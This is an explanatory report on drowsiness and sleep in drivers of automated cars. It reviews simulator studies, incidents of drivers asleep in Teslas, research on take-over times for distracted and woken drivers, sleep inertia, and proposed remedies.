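Drivers who reached level 5 received a take-over request about five seconds before they would have hit an obstacle. Nobody crashed, and the drowsy drivers responded as quickly as 16 others who had been in the automated car for only three minutes. The drowsy drivers swerved harder, with nearly twice the peak sideways acceleration. This was the only significant difference among eight comparisons, and if the eight were independent, chance alone would produce at least one about a third of the time. The two groups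 did not differ in blinking or eye closure. The researchers took this to mean that self-reports reveal drowsiness earlier than cameras do, but participants who knew that the experiment was about drowsiness may have been quick to report it.

The UDV and Delft figures of about 15 minutes come from dull simulator drives, where falling asleep has no consequences. Neither study recorded brain activity, so the point at which drowsiness became sleep is unknown. Both still show that a good night's sleep is not enough to keep people alert when they have nothing to do.

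### Owners who say they stay alert

Many Tesla owners dispute the idea that automation makes drivers fall asleep, according to MSPoweruser's *Tesla fans push back against perception Autopilot puts you to sleep*. They argue that supervising is a job in itself, and less tiring than steering for hours.

The Utah commuting study gives them some support, since its drivers looked no more tired with automation on than on days when they drove manually. But a commute has traffic, junctions and a foreseeable end, while UDV's drivers sat for up to an hour with nothing to do. Both results could be right, in which case the risk is concentrated in night driving and long, quiet motorway drives.

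An owner's impression is weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *You (Yes, YOU!) Can Fall Asleep While Using ADAS* (2022) argues that drivers can doze without knowing it, which fits what sleep researchers find when they wake people from N1. A driver who has dozed off several times on an uneventful road may honestly report staying alert throughout.

Some owners also trust the car to wake them if they doze off, and one told Fedore that it does. It may well do so most of the time, but an owner whom the car failed to wake might not know that he had slept.

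### How many people want to sleep

Tomzig, Edelmann and Rittger surveyed 280 people online, balanced by age and gender, and 40 per cent said they intended to sleep during automated driving. Some participants imagined a commute and others a holiday trip, in a car that would stop either at a rest area or on the hard shoulder if they failed to take over. The type of trip and the stopping place both affected how people wanted to be woken. Many wanted the car to wake them before the end of the drive, and participants expected to be groggy and wanted help after waking.

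The survey shows that designers of such cars should plan for sleep as an ordinary use. The sample was not random, but a random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which would not change that conclusion.

The 40 per cent figure cannot be used to predict how many people will be asleep at any moment. The participants were imagining a car they had probably never ridden in, and someone who likes the idea of a nap may find it hard to sleep in a moving car, or may do so only rarely. The figure also does not apply to Level 2 or Level 3, where sleeping is against the rules, and it leaves out people who doze off without intending to. Some of UDV's rested drivers, for example, probably fell asleep even though they had come to take part in a driving experiment.

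### Sleeping drivers on the road

In 2012 and 2013, Google lent its employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees had promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were filming them, but one fell asleep. Others used their phones or put on make-up, and one turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop. Google's self-driving project later became Waymo, whose head, John Krafcik, said in 2017 that the footage had led the company to stop developing features that relied on a driver to take over. Google switched to cars that needed no driver and in 2014 unveiled a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

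Carmakers later sold systems that need supervision, and reports of sleeping drivers followed. Alcohol played a part in some early cases. Fortune (2018) reports that police arrested a man on suspicion of drunk driving after he passed out in a Tesla crossing the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge on Autopilot. A drunk driver may be harder to wake than a tired one, so a design that relies on an alarm has to allow for both.

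The most serious recent case happened shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with cones and flares after a fatal crash. A Tesla drove into the closure at motorway speed and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver, a 22-year-old man, had minor injuries and told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

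Investigators have confirmed little of this beyond the crash itself. Digital Trends reports that investigators have not independently verified that FSD was on, and that the Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) notes that police have not said whether the car gave any warnings or whether the driver faces charges. The car's data logs could settle the first two points, but the Highway Patrol does not appear to have published anything from them by early December.

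The driver had little to gain by saying he was asleep, so that claim is fairly credible. He had more reason to say the car was driving, because that would shift some of the blame to the car. If both claims are true, the car failed to stop for a closed road and failed to respond to its sleeping driver by waking him or stopping. If FSD was off, the crash is an ordinary case of falling asleep at the wheel and is not evidence about automation.

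In November 2026, Ontario police stopped a Tesla Model Y in Ottawa whose driver's eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports that the driver faces a charge with a penalty of 490 Canadian dollars, and that police in Canada caught other such drivers during the year. In July, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car.

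The figure that people quote most in the United States comes from an NBC News investigation, which found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. NBC also found 13 California drivers whom police had cited for such behaviour. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, quoted the count of 43 in a September 2026 letter to the transport secretary, and his office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), credits it to NBC. NBC probably published the investigation in late August, since *Tesla Owners Increasingly Napping While Driving* (2026), Modern Action's short digest of an NBC report on the subject, is dated 25 August.

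The letter also raises a problem that WIRED had reported. After a 2025 software update, some people driving their Teslas manually began seeing the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". FSD might prevent a crash by keeping the car in its lane when the driver nods off. But UDV's short sleepers became moderately tired in half the time when the car did the driving, so FSD might also make the driver more likely to sleep through a hazard that the car cannot handle. A message telling the driver to stop and rest would avoid that trade-off.

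### Why the cases give no rate

Videos from the road show that people sleep in cars they are supposed to supervise, but they can't show how often, because nobody knows what share of these episodes end up on video. The 43 videos would represent 43,000 episodes if one in 1,000 is filmed, or 4.3 million if one in 100,000 is.

Some of the people in such videos may be awake. InsideEVs reported that a woman who appeared to be asleep in one clip told commenters her eyes were open. Tesla has said, in a statement quoted by Comic Sands, that many of these videos look like pranks or hoaxes. ABC7 News could not confirm that a man filmed in May 2026 with his eyes closed and his head back was asleep.

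Police records miss many cases. A witness filmed a woman who appeared to be asleep at the wheel on a motorway in Colton, California, but officers could not find her, according to KABC's *Tesla driver caught on video sleeping behind the wheel* (2026). Colorado troopers also failed to find a Tesla in which both the driver and the passenger appeared to be asleep.

Seventeen of the videos are from 2026, compared with 26 from all earlier years. Sleeping at the wheel may be becoming more common, but the number of videos could also have risen because more cars have the system and more people are looking for sleeping drivers to film.

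To calculate how often drivers fall asleep with the system on, researchers would need to know how many hours drivers use it and how many times they fall asleep in those hours. To show whether automation makes drivers fall asleep more often, they would also need the same numbers for similar drivers driving the same cars manually, on similar roads and at similar times of day. They would have to define sleep in advance, for instance by how long the eyes stay closed, and check that definition against brain activity in at least some drivers.

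Federal crash reports do not show how often drivers fall asleep. Carmakers must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, according to Electrek. Tesla blacks out the crash description and software version in almost all its reports, according to another Electrek article, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the driver was asleep. Krishnamoorthi asked the regulator how many incidents involving drowsy or inattentive drivers it had identified since January 2024, but even a full answer would count only the lapses that ended in a crash.

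Ordinary research studies are too small to measure how often drivers fall asleep. The 14-month trial of a pre-production Level 2 system covered about 355,000 miles, or roughly 6,000 hours at 60 mph. If drivers fell asleep once in every 10,000 hours, the trial would more likely than not record no cases. Tesla's cars already have cabin cameras and log when FSD is on, so the company could publish drowsiness alerts per 1,000 hours with and without FSD. Those figures would miss drivers whose eyes are hidden from the camera, but they would be a far better measure than a count of videos of sleeping drivers.

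## How long a distracted but awake driver needs to take over

An awake driver who is busy with a screen starts steering or braking, on average, two to four seconds after a take-over request. Understanding what the surrounding traffic is doing can take several seconds more. If drivers get only enough time to start steering or braking, they may be back in control before they know what is around the car.

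### The steps and their order

A take-over has seven steps, and some can overlap.

| Step | What the driver needs first |
| --- | --- |
| Notice the signal | Nothing |
| Put down the object in hand | To have noticed the signal |
| Look up at the road | To have noticed the signal |
| Put hands and feet on the controls | To have noticed the signal, and a free hand |
| Understand the scene | Eyes on the road |
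| Choose what to do | At least a rough understanding of the scene |
| Steer or brake | A choice, with hands and feet in place |

After noticing the signal, the driver prepares physically and mentally at the same time. Physical preparation involves putting down any object, placing hands on the wheel and moving feet to the pedals. Mental preparation involves looking at the road, understanding the situation and choosing a response. The driver can carry out that response only when both are complete.

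A driver generally prepares to take over physically and mentally at the same time, and can act only when both are done. As an invented example, suppose a driver notices the request after 0.5 seconds, then takes 1.5 seconds to put down her phone and 0.8 seconds to reach the wheel and pedals. She is physically ready at 2.8 seconds. Meanwhile, she takes 0.5 seconds to look up, 1.0 to understand the scene and 0.3 to choose a response, so she is mentally ready at 2.3 seconds but can't act until 2.8. Without the phone, she would be physically ready at 1.3 seconds but would still act only at 2.3, so removing a 1.5-second step saves half a second. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite their own experiment, in which moving the arms from an activity to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

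Drivers can also skip steps. Someone who brakes hard at the alarm, before understanding the scene, has a short take-over time but may get hit from behind.

### Seconds and metres

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres per second, so if the driver has 10 seconds to take over, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

| Speed | Metres per second | Average take-over (2.72 s) | 7 s | 10 s | Hard braking to a stop, dry road |
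| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 16.7 | 45 m | 117 m | 167 m | 20 m |
| 80 km/h | 22.2 | 60 m | 156 m | 222 m | 35 m |
| 110 km/h | 30.6 | 83 m | 214 m | 306 m | 67 m |
| 130 km/h | 36.1 | 98 m | 253 m | 361 m | 93 m |

The braking distances in the last column assume deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. To stop for a stationary obstacle, the car has to detect it at that distance plus the distance covered during the time budget. At 130 km/h, a 10-second budget requires detection about 450 metres away. If the car detects the obstacle at 300 metres and holds its speed, the budget is only 5.7 seconds.

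Slowing down gives the driver much more time. If the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment it issues the takeover request, the driver has about 12 seconds within the same 300 metres before hard braking becomes necessary. However, the traffic behind may not expect a car to slow down in a motorway lane.

### What makes drivers slower

The 2.72-second average comes from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It is an average of 520 group averages, so individual drivers vary more than those figures do. The most useful results come from experiments that changed one condition and kept the rest the same.

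| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time | Distance at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | 49 m |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | 48 m |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | 10 m |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s | 18 m |
| Second take-over rather than first | −1.00 s | 36 m |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s | 51 m |
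| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s | 20 m |

\* Based on five or fewer experiments.

Holding a device delays a driver's take-over far more than looking at a mounted one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use hand-held devices where take-overs can be urgent, and that a mounted display could be safer. This is relevant to the phones and laptops that GM has said drivers might use with its eyes-off system.

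The 1.33 seconds may overstate how much holding a device delays a takeover in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, which adjusts for urgency and other conditions. It predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task on a fixed screen and gets an audible request in an urgent situation with no traffic to consider. Holding the device raises this to 2.71 seconds, an increase of 0.56 seconds. If the driver also has to allow for other road users, the model predicts about 3.25 seconds.

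The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age, although reactions generally slow as people get older. Older drivers may compensate by becoming less absorbed in other activities or by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry.

Real drivers may be slower than these averages. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time. An owner who gets an urgent request once a year will respond more like a first-timer. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. However, only five experiments used real cars, and people have less reason to hurry in a simulator, which would make the averages longer than real takeover times.

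Road data show faster responses. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. But these drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to be ready, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

Designers also need to know how long the slowest drivers take. The review lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about one in 100 would need more than 10 seconds. These drivers were under little time pressure, so some could probably have been quicker. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a generally safe time budget, because crashes come from the extremes.

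### Why more time makes drivers slower and often better

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review that found average take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. The highest average in the meta-analysis, 19.79 seconds, comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to respond as fast as they could.

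Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from braking research between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, adjust their position in the seat and look at the traffic before they touch the controls. When time is short, they act first, and in several experiments they braked or steered harshly as a result. A short average take-over time in a test report may therefore mean only that the test gave drivers little time.

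A longer time budget does not always lead to a slower takeover. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, average takeover times rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 with 15. Two other experiments found almost no difference in takeover time between budgets of 4 to 4.5 seconds and 7 to 7.5 seconds.

Researchers have most often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but an influential 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues found that drivers with 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation. The experiments in the review recommend 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the observed take-over times from these recommendations and found an average margin of 6.0 seconds, on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add such a margin.

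The 6-second margin is weaker evidence than it looks. In six of the nine listed experiments that compared several time budgets, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, and in five of those six it was 8 seconds or less. Such experiments can show that 4 seconds is too short, but not at what point extra time stops helping.

Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long. They propose an inverted U, in which take-overs improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or find it annoying. Nobody has yet fitted this curve to data. Most of the proposed decline is in comfort and efficiency, and in one experiment older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The safety risk of giving drivers too little time is much better established than the risk of giving them too much.

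### Hands return before attention does

The best road evidence on distracted take-overs comes from Cadillacs with GM's Super Cruise. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer) describes 14 Boston-area drivers who each had one of the cars for a month in 2018 or 2019. They drove 5,514 miles with the system on, and it handed back the steering 265 times, about once every 21 miles, for reasons such as roadworks, a system fault or the driver accelerating.

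The researchers coded the video of 187 of these events frame by frame. In the five seconds before the system disengaged, 83 per cent of glances went to the road and 8 per cent to the instrument cluster behind the wheel. In the five seconds after, 68 per cent went to the road and 27 per cent to the instruments. Drivers were apparently checking the instruments for an explanation just when they had to start steering.

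Before the event, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 per cent of the time, and shortly afterwards only 21 per cent. In the journal version of the study, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) report that the share of drivers with at least one hand on the wheel levelled off after 1.5 seconds, while glances to the road took 6.1 seconds to begin to recover. At 110 km/h, a car travels 186 metres in 6.1 seconds. A steering-wheel sensor would have registered the driver as back in control for most of that distance.

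A spoken explanation, or one projected onto the windscreen, might keep more drivers looking at the road. Gershon and colleagues acknowledge that the glance pattern probably depends on the vehicle's displays, so it may differ in other car models.

Drivers resumed steering sooner if they had at least one hand on the wheel, taking 1.8 seconds on average compared with 2.4 seconds with no hands on it. They chose when to let go, so some of the gap may come from drivers who took hold because they could already see trouble coming. In 89 per cent of cases the car also kept controlling its speed, so these drivers had less to take over than a Level 3 driver would. They had also mostly been watching the road, whereas a driver looking up from a film would start out less aware of the traffic.

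### Knowing the scene and having capacity to spare

If hands on the wheel are a poor sign that a driver is ready to take over, two other possible signs are situation awareness and spare capacity. Situation awareness means perceiving what is on the road, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Spare capacity is the gap between what the driver can handle and what the situation demands.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to separate awareness from capacity. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, 7 seconds before they would have hit a crash ahead. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each request, the drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty, pressing a button when a blue box reappeared in an earlier position. The researchers measured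 awareness and capacity with questionnaires and eye tracking, then tested how much each improved a computer model's predictions over those based on age, experience and driving style alone.

| Predicted measure | Error reduction from adding awareness | Error reduction from adding spare capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
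| Take-over time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |

Drivers who knew more about the scene made the first, almost automatic movements sooner. Drivers with more spare mental capacity made their first deliberate input sooner and drove more smoothly. This helps explain why the time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel predicts little about how they then drive.

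A car cannot yet use the experiment's results to predict whether a driver is ready. Drivers rated their capability and the difficulty of the task after each take-over, so some may have rated the task as difficult because they had just braked too hard. Some of the eye measures also came from the take-over itself. Even with these ratings and measures, the best model's predictions of take-over time were off by an average of 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 32 metres. Neither awareness nor capacity improved predictions of how close drivers came to a collision.

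More recent work looks for physiological signs that a driver is ready to take over. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers in a simulator take over for a pedestrian in the road or a crashed car, after talking, doing a spoken memory task or doing nothing. From their first input, drivers took about 15 seconds to get clear of the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the crashed car. Neither talking nor the memory task made a significant difference to these times. They do not include take-over time, which ends at the driver's first input, and they partly reflect the difference between a moving pedestrian and a stationary car.

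Azimi and colleagues also measured sweating, heartbeat and blood flow in the front of the brain. Contrary to what they expected, drivers who had been doing nothing found the take-over more demanding than those who had been doing the memory task, and showed more bursts of sweating. Waiting for something to go wrong may itself be a strain, or drivers may have neglected the memory task to watch the road. Drivers could therefore perform similarly while in different internal states, although the simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second and could have missed small differences in control.

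### When no request comes

A Level 2 supervisor may get no take-over request, because the system has not detected its own failure or the hazard ahead. An alarm can alert a driver wherever they are looking, but without one, the driver has to be looking at the road or feel the car move before the other steps of taking over can start. If the driver is glancing at a phone, the time until they look up is added to the take-over time.

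In Zhang and colleagues' data, take-overs averaged 2.14 seconds from Level 2 and 2.80 seconds from higher levels. Level 2 drivers may be slower in ordinary use, because participants in those experiments had the job of monitoring the road and knew that researchers were observing them. In experiments that tested the same situation with and without a take-over request, people were 0.58 seconds slower without one. Drivers who never reacted are missing from these data as well.

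A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. Suppose it is rounding a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 130 km/h when the steering assistance drops out without warning and the wheels straighten. The car reaches the lane marking after 40 metres, or 1.1 seconds. If the driver starts steering after 1.8 seconds, the hands-on average from the Super Cruise study, the car has moved 2.1 metres sideways relative to the lane. After 2.4 seconds, the hands-free average, it has moved nearly 3.8 metres, more than the width of the lane. Both averages come from drivers who had a warning.

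Drivers looking at a hazard may still fail to avoid it because they expect the car to do so. In test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 21 of 76 drivers supervising a very reliable system hit a car or a bag in their path while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

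Designers of a Level 3 system can compare how long drivers need to take over during an activity with how much warning the car gives, and make the car warn earlier if that time is too short. They cannot make this comparison for a Level 2 system that fails silently, because the driver gets no warning and the time available depends on the hazard. Evidence that people respond quickly to an alarm therefore does not justify an activity that takes a supervising driver's eyes off the road.

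## How long a driver woken from sleep needs to take over

In driving simulators, people who wake to a take-over request can switch off the automation within 15 seconds, but they drive badly for several minutes afterwards. When nobody hurries them, they average about a minute and a half to take over. Anyone setting a time budget for sleeping drivers must decide whether it covers only reaching the controls or also becoming fit to drive.

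### Sleep stages and sleep inertia

Researchers identify sleep stages with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In light sleep (N1), the rhythms of relaxed wakefulness give way to slower waves. Stable sleep (N2) adds short bursts of faster activity, and in deep sleep (N3) very slow delta waves dominate. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) puts N1 at 2 to 5 per cent of a night's sleep, N2 at about half and N3 at 13 to 23 per cent. Most of the rest is rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when people dream vividly and their muscles are almost paralysed. N3 comes mainly in the first few hours, so someone who naps for an hour in a car may wake from N3 but is unlikely to reach REM.

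For a while after people wake, their brain activity still looks partly like sleep and they think slowly. This sleep inertia is usually strongest after N3, weaker after N2 and mild after N1. Being woken by an alarm makes it worse. When people wake by themselves, their heart rate starts to rise beforehand, whereas an alarm gives the body no time to prepare. A take-over request wakes a sleeping driver in the same way as an alarm.

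Time of day and lost sleep also affect sleep inertia. Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues reviewed 70 studies for the European Union's aviation safety agency in *Duration of sleep inertia* (2023). Inertia was worse when people woke during their biological night, and naps that ended around 4 or 5 a.m. left people groggier than daytime naps. People who are short of sleep also enter deep sleep sooner. A driver who dozes off on the way home from a night shift may be affected by both the time of day and lost sleep.

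### How long inertia lasts

Fischer and colleagues found that sleep inertia lasted between zero and 35 minutes after daytime naps. After naps and awakenings at night, it lasted between 2.5 and 30 minutes in most studies, though hospital interns in one study reacted more slowly for an hour. The impairment is worst in the first few minutes. Bruck and Pisani woke people at night and had them make decisions about a simulated wildfire. The participants performed about 50 per cent below their best in the first three minutes, and most of the impairment had gone after 20 minutes.

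The measured durations of sleep inertia may be too short. Most researchers counted inertia as over once performance showed no statistically significant difference from normal, and a difference stops being significant sooner in a small study. Many also tested people only every 20 or 30 minutes.

After a full night's sleep, sleep inertia fades gradually. Researchers describe this with a time constant, the time inertia takes to fall to 37 per cent of its initial strength. Four studies put the time constant for how alert people feel at 20 to 40 minutes, so after 20 minutes awake people would still feel between 37 and 61 per cent of their initial grogginess. But Fischer and colleagues found no clear link between how impaired people felt and how impaired they were, so a car cannot rely solely on a driver's own judgement of whether he or she is ready.

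### Fifteen seconds or less

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Take-Over Requests after Waking in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that when the request came less than 5 seconds before the event, drivers needed a visual message to understand quickly what was happening on the road. With more than 10 seconds, the form of the request made little difference. To represent sleep, the researchers had people close their eyes for about 12 minutes, and then blurred the screens to imitate waking, so the results may apply better to resting drivers than to sleeping ones.

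Johanna Wörle and colleagues used EEG to make sure that drivers in their simulator experiments were asleep. Participants slept no more than four hours the night before and arrived early in the morning. The researchers waited until the EEG showed stable N2 sleep and woke people after 15 to 20 minutes. In one of these experiments, *Sleep inertia in automated driving* (Wörle, Metz and Baumann, 2021), 31 drivers had 15 seconds to take over. All of them did so in time, but they made more driving errors than when alert. Their lane keeping was worst in the first three minutes and then improved quickly. They also drove more slowly and held their speed less steadily for at least the ten minutes that the researchers measured.

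Even if all 31 drivers in a study take over within 15 seconds, other drivers might not. If 9 per cent of all drivers would miss that deadline, a sample of 31 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

Fischer and colleagues compare these drivers with drunk ones. Lane deviations reached 0.25 metres after sleep, against 0.05 metres at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent in the same simulator. The two figures are probably not comparable. In *Are Drivers Allowed to Sleep?*, Schwarze, Diederichs and colleagues (2023) report a typical deviation of about 0.25 metres in drivers who had not slept, measured in another simulator. The drunk drivers' 0.05 metres may therefore be an increase over sober driving, while the 0.25 is a total.

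### Thirty seconds, lying back

Tomzig and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments and reported it in two papers. Their 24 participants, aged 22 to 66, were told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, and on average they slept almost exactly that. They came to the simulator on three evenings and could nap for up to 20 minutes on one, 40 on another and 60 on a third. When they switched the automation on, the backrest reclined to 45 degrees and a voice told them whether they could sleep. For comparison, each participant also took over once after staying awake and listening to a podcast during a five-minute automated drive.

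At the end of each automated drive, the seat rose by itself, a tone sounded and a voice warned that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous for the last five seconds. If the driver did nothing, the car stopped. Participants took over on a straight, empty country road, then drove through a town for five to ten minutes.

The woken drivers took 16.4 seconds on average to switch off the automation, with a standard deviation of 6.4. A car at 130 km/h covers about 590 metres in that time. The average is six times the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found across experiments with mostly awake drivers. The woken drivers presumably spent some of the extra time waiting for the seat, and with 30 seconds available, they had less reason to hurry.

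The take-over request woke people from N1 in ten drives, from N2 in 34 and from N3 in three. In another 20 drives with a chance to sleep they were already awake, and in five the EEG was too noisy to score. *Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), the paper on driving performance, reports that longer nap opportunities led to slower take-overs but not to more sleepiness or more driving errors. The last sleep stage predicted errors better than the length of the nap opportunity did. People made more errors after waking from N2 or N3 than when they had already been awake, and errors also rose with the proportion of deep sleep. After N1, people were sleepier and slower to take over but did not make significantly more errors, so a test that measured only take-over time would have made N1 look like the most harmful stage.

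The researchers could choose how long people had to sleep but not which sleep stage they woke from, so other differences between the drives may explain part of this result. Comparing each person with themselves reduces that problem. Three awakenings from N3 are too few to show how much worse waking from N3 is than waking from N2.

The paper on the arousal paradox explains why a driver who has just woken is hard to judge from outside. In the first 30 seconds after taking over, people woken from N2 or N3 sleep had an average heart rate of 104 beats per minute. Using a model, the researchers estimated that this group's heart rate was about 9.5 beats per minute higher than that of people who had already been awake. Yet during the take-over, the woken group had shown nearly twice as much delta activity, the slow brain waves typical of deep sleep. The gap was much smaller over the next 30 seconds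 and no longer significant after that. Those with the most delta activity also tended to feel sleepiest and have the fastest heart rates.

Movement probably produced some of the delta signal, since even people who had been awake showed nearly three times as much during the take-over as just after it. But both groups had to sit up and reach for the controls, so movement is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the fast heart rate was a stress response to a demanding task. A car that relied on a high pulse to detect alertness would wrongly classify these drivers as alert.

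### A minute or more

In a 2020 experiment, Wörle and colleagues gave drivers woken from sleep 60 seconds to take over in situations such as construction vehicles blocking several lanes. According to Fischer and colleagues, all of the drivers took over in time, but they reacted about 3 seconds more slowly than when they were already awake.

In *Sleep and take-over in automated driving*, Hirsch, Diederichs and colleagues (2020) had people take over one, seven or 15 minutes after waking. They found no significant differences in lane keeping, braking or mental workload between these groups and a group that had not slept. This is only partly reassuring, because the participants were not short of sleep and took a short afternoon nap, so their sleep inertia was probably mild. With 44 people in four groups, the experiment could also have missed small or moderate effects. One minute was enough for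 a successful take-over but made it hectic, while waiting 15 minutes made some drivers tired. The researchers recommend allowing between one and seven minutes.

Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes have also tested take-overs without time pressure. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) timed nine people on 33 drives, from the alarm until they switched to manual driving. This took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. A group of nine is unlikely to include anyone as slow as the slowest of several hundred people, so carmakers should not treat 3.5 minutes as an upper limit.

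Schwarze and colleagues report a longer average of 3.56 minutes for 13 people, with a narrow range of 3.15 to 4.09. These times mainly reflect how long the experiment made participants wait. After the alarm, they did two minutes of mental arithmetic and rated their sleepiness while the car stayed in a traffic jam for about three minutes. The car issued the takeover request only once the jam began to clear.

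### Why some results are in seconds and others in minutes

| Experiment | Drivers | Time allowed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wörle and colleagues, 2021 | 31, short of sleep | 15 s | All took over in time |
| Tomzig and colleagues, 2025 | 24, short of sleep | 30 s | 16.4 s on average |
| Wörle and colleagues, 2020 | Short of sleep | 60 s | All took over in time |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 2020 | 44, rested | 1, 7 or 15 min after waking | No significant difference in driving |
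| Diederichs and colleagues, 2025 | 9 | No deadline | 1.5 min on average, about 3.5 at most |
| Schwarze and colleagues, 2023 | 13, rested | No deadline | 3.56 min on average, including the arithmetic |

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, as the experiments with distracted drivers also showed. Studies that report takeover times in seconds measured how fast drivers can reach the controls when they have to, while those that report minutes let drivers choose how long to take. Neither result shows when drivers are driving normally again. In Wörle's experiments, lane keeping took three to five minutes to recover, and speed had not fully recovered after ten minutes.

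Fraunhofer researchers estimate that a resting driver needs about ten seconds to take over, while a driver woken from sleep needs at least two minutes, according to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*. In *A Model of Driver Readiness After Sleep*, Hild, Lerch and Diederichs (2026) propose that cars distinguish four states: ready to drive, relaxing, sleeping and affected by sleep inertia. The fourth state is useful because a car that checked only for open eyes would classify a driver who had just woken as ready.

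### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Aviation offers a model, often called the NASA nap. On long flights, a pilot may nap for up to 40 minutes while a colleague flies, and guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after waking before returning to duty. But in 2011, an Air Canada first officer resumed work less than a minute after waking, and passengers were injured in the incident that followed. According to the incident report, the main cause was sleep inertia.

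Tomzig and colleagues conclude that the NASA nap does not suit driving, because shorter naps did not reduce errors. But they tested the nap without the recovery time that should follow it, since participants had to drive as soon as they woke. Fischer and colleagues, however, conclude that sleep inertia decreases when people nap for 20 minutes or less. In one experiment, people who woke at 4 a.m. had almost no inertia after a ten-minute nap, but after a 30-minute nap they were still less alert than normal 47 minutes later. Limiting nap length therefore helps some people but does not reliably prevent inertia. Tired drivers may reach N2 sleep within a few minutes, and Schwarze and colleagues found signs of slower thinking after 10 to 20 minutes of sleep even in rested people.

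Waking the driver from N1 might reduce errors, but the support for this comes from the ten N1 awakenings in Tomzig's experiment, after which people were still sleepy and slow to take over. The car would also have to recognize N1 without electrodes on the driver's head. Fraunhofer IOSB's *SALSA* describes a research project developing AI to detect when a driver is asleep or waking. The project is due to run until June 2027, and its partners include Audi and Porsche. Even with a perfect detector, the car might have to wait for the driver to enter N1, so this could work only when the time of waking is flexible.

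Waking the driver well before a takeover has the best support, because most studies find that the worst of the sleep inertia fades with time awake. Their results differ on how early to wake the driver. Hirsch and colleagues compared several intervals between waking and takeover, but only in rested drivers, who are the least likely to need a long one.

Wörle and colleagues also tried an activation procedure in which 21 drivers played a reaction game on a tablet after waking. *Resync* (Colley, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants found it helpful. It raised their arousal for a while but not their wellbeing or motivation. The researchers did not report its effect on driving, so there is no evidence yet that it makes anyone safer.

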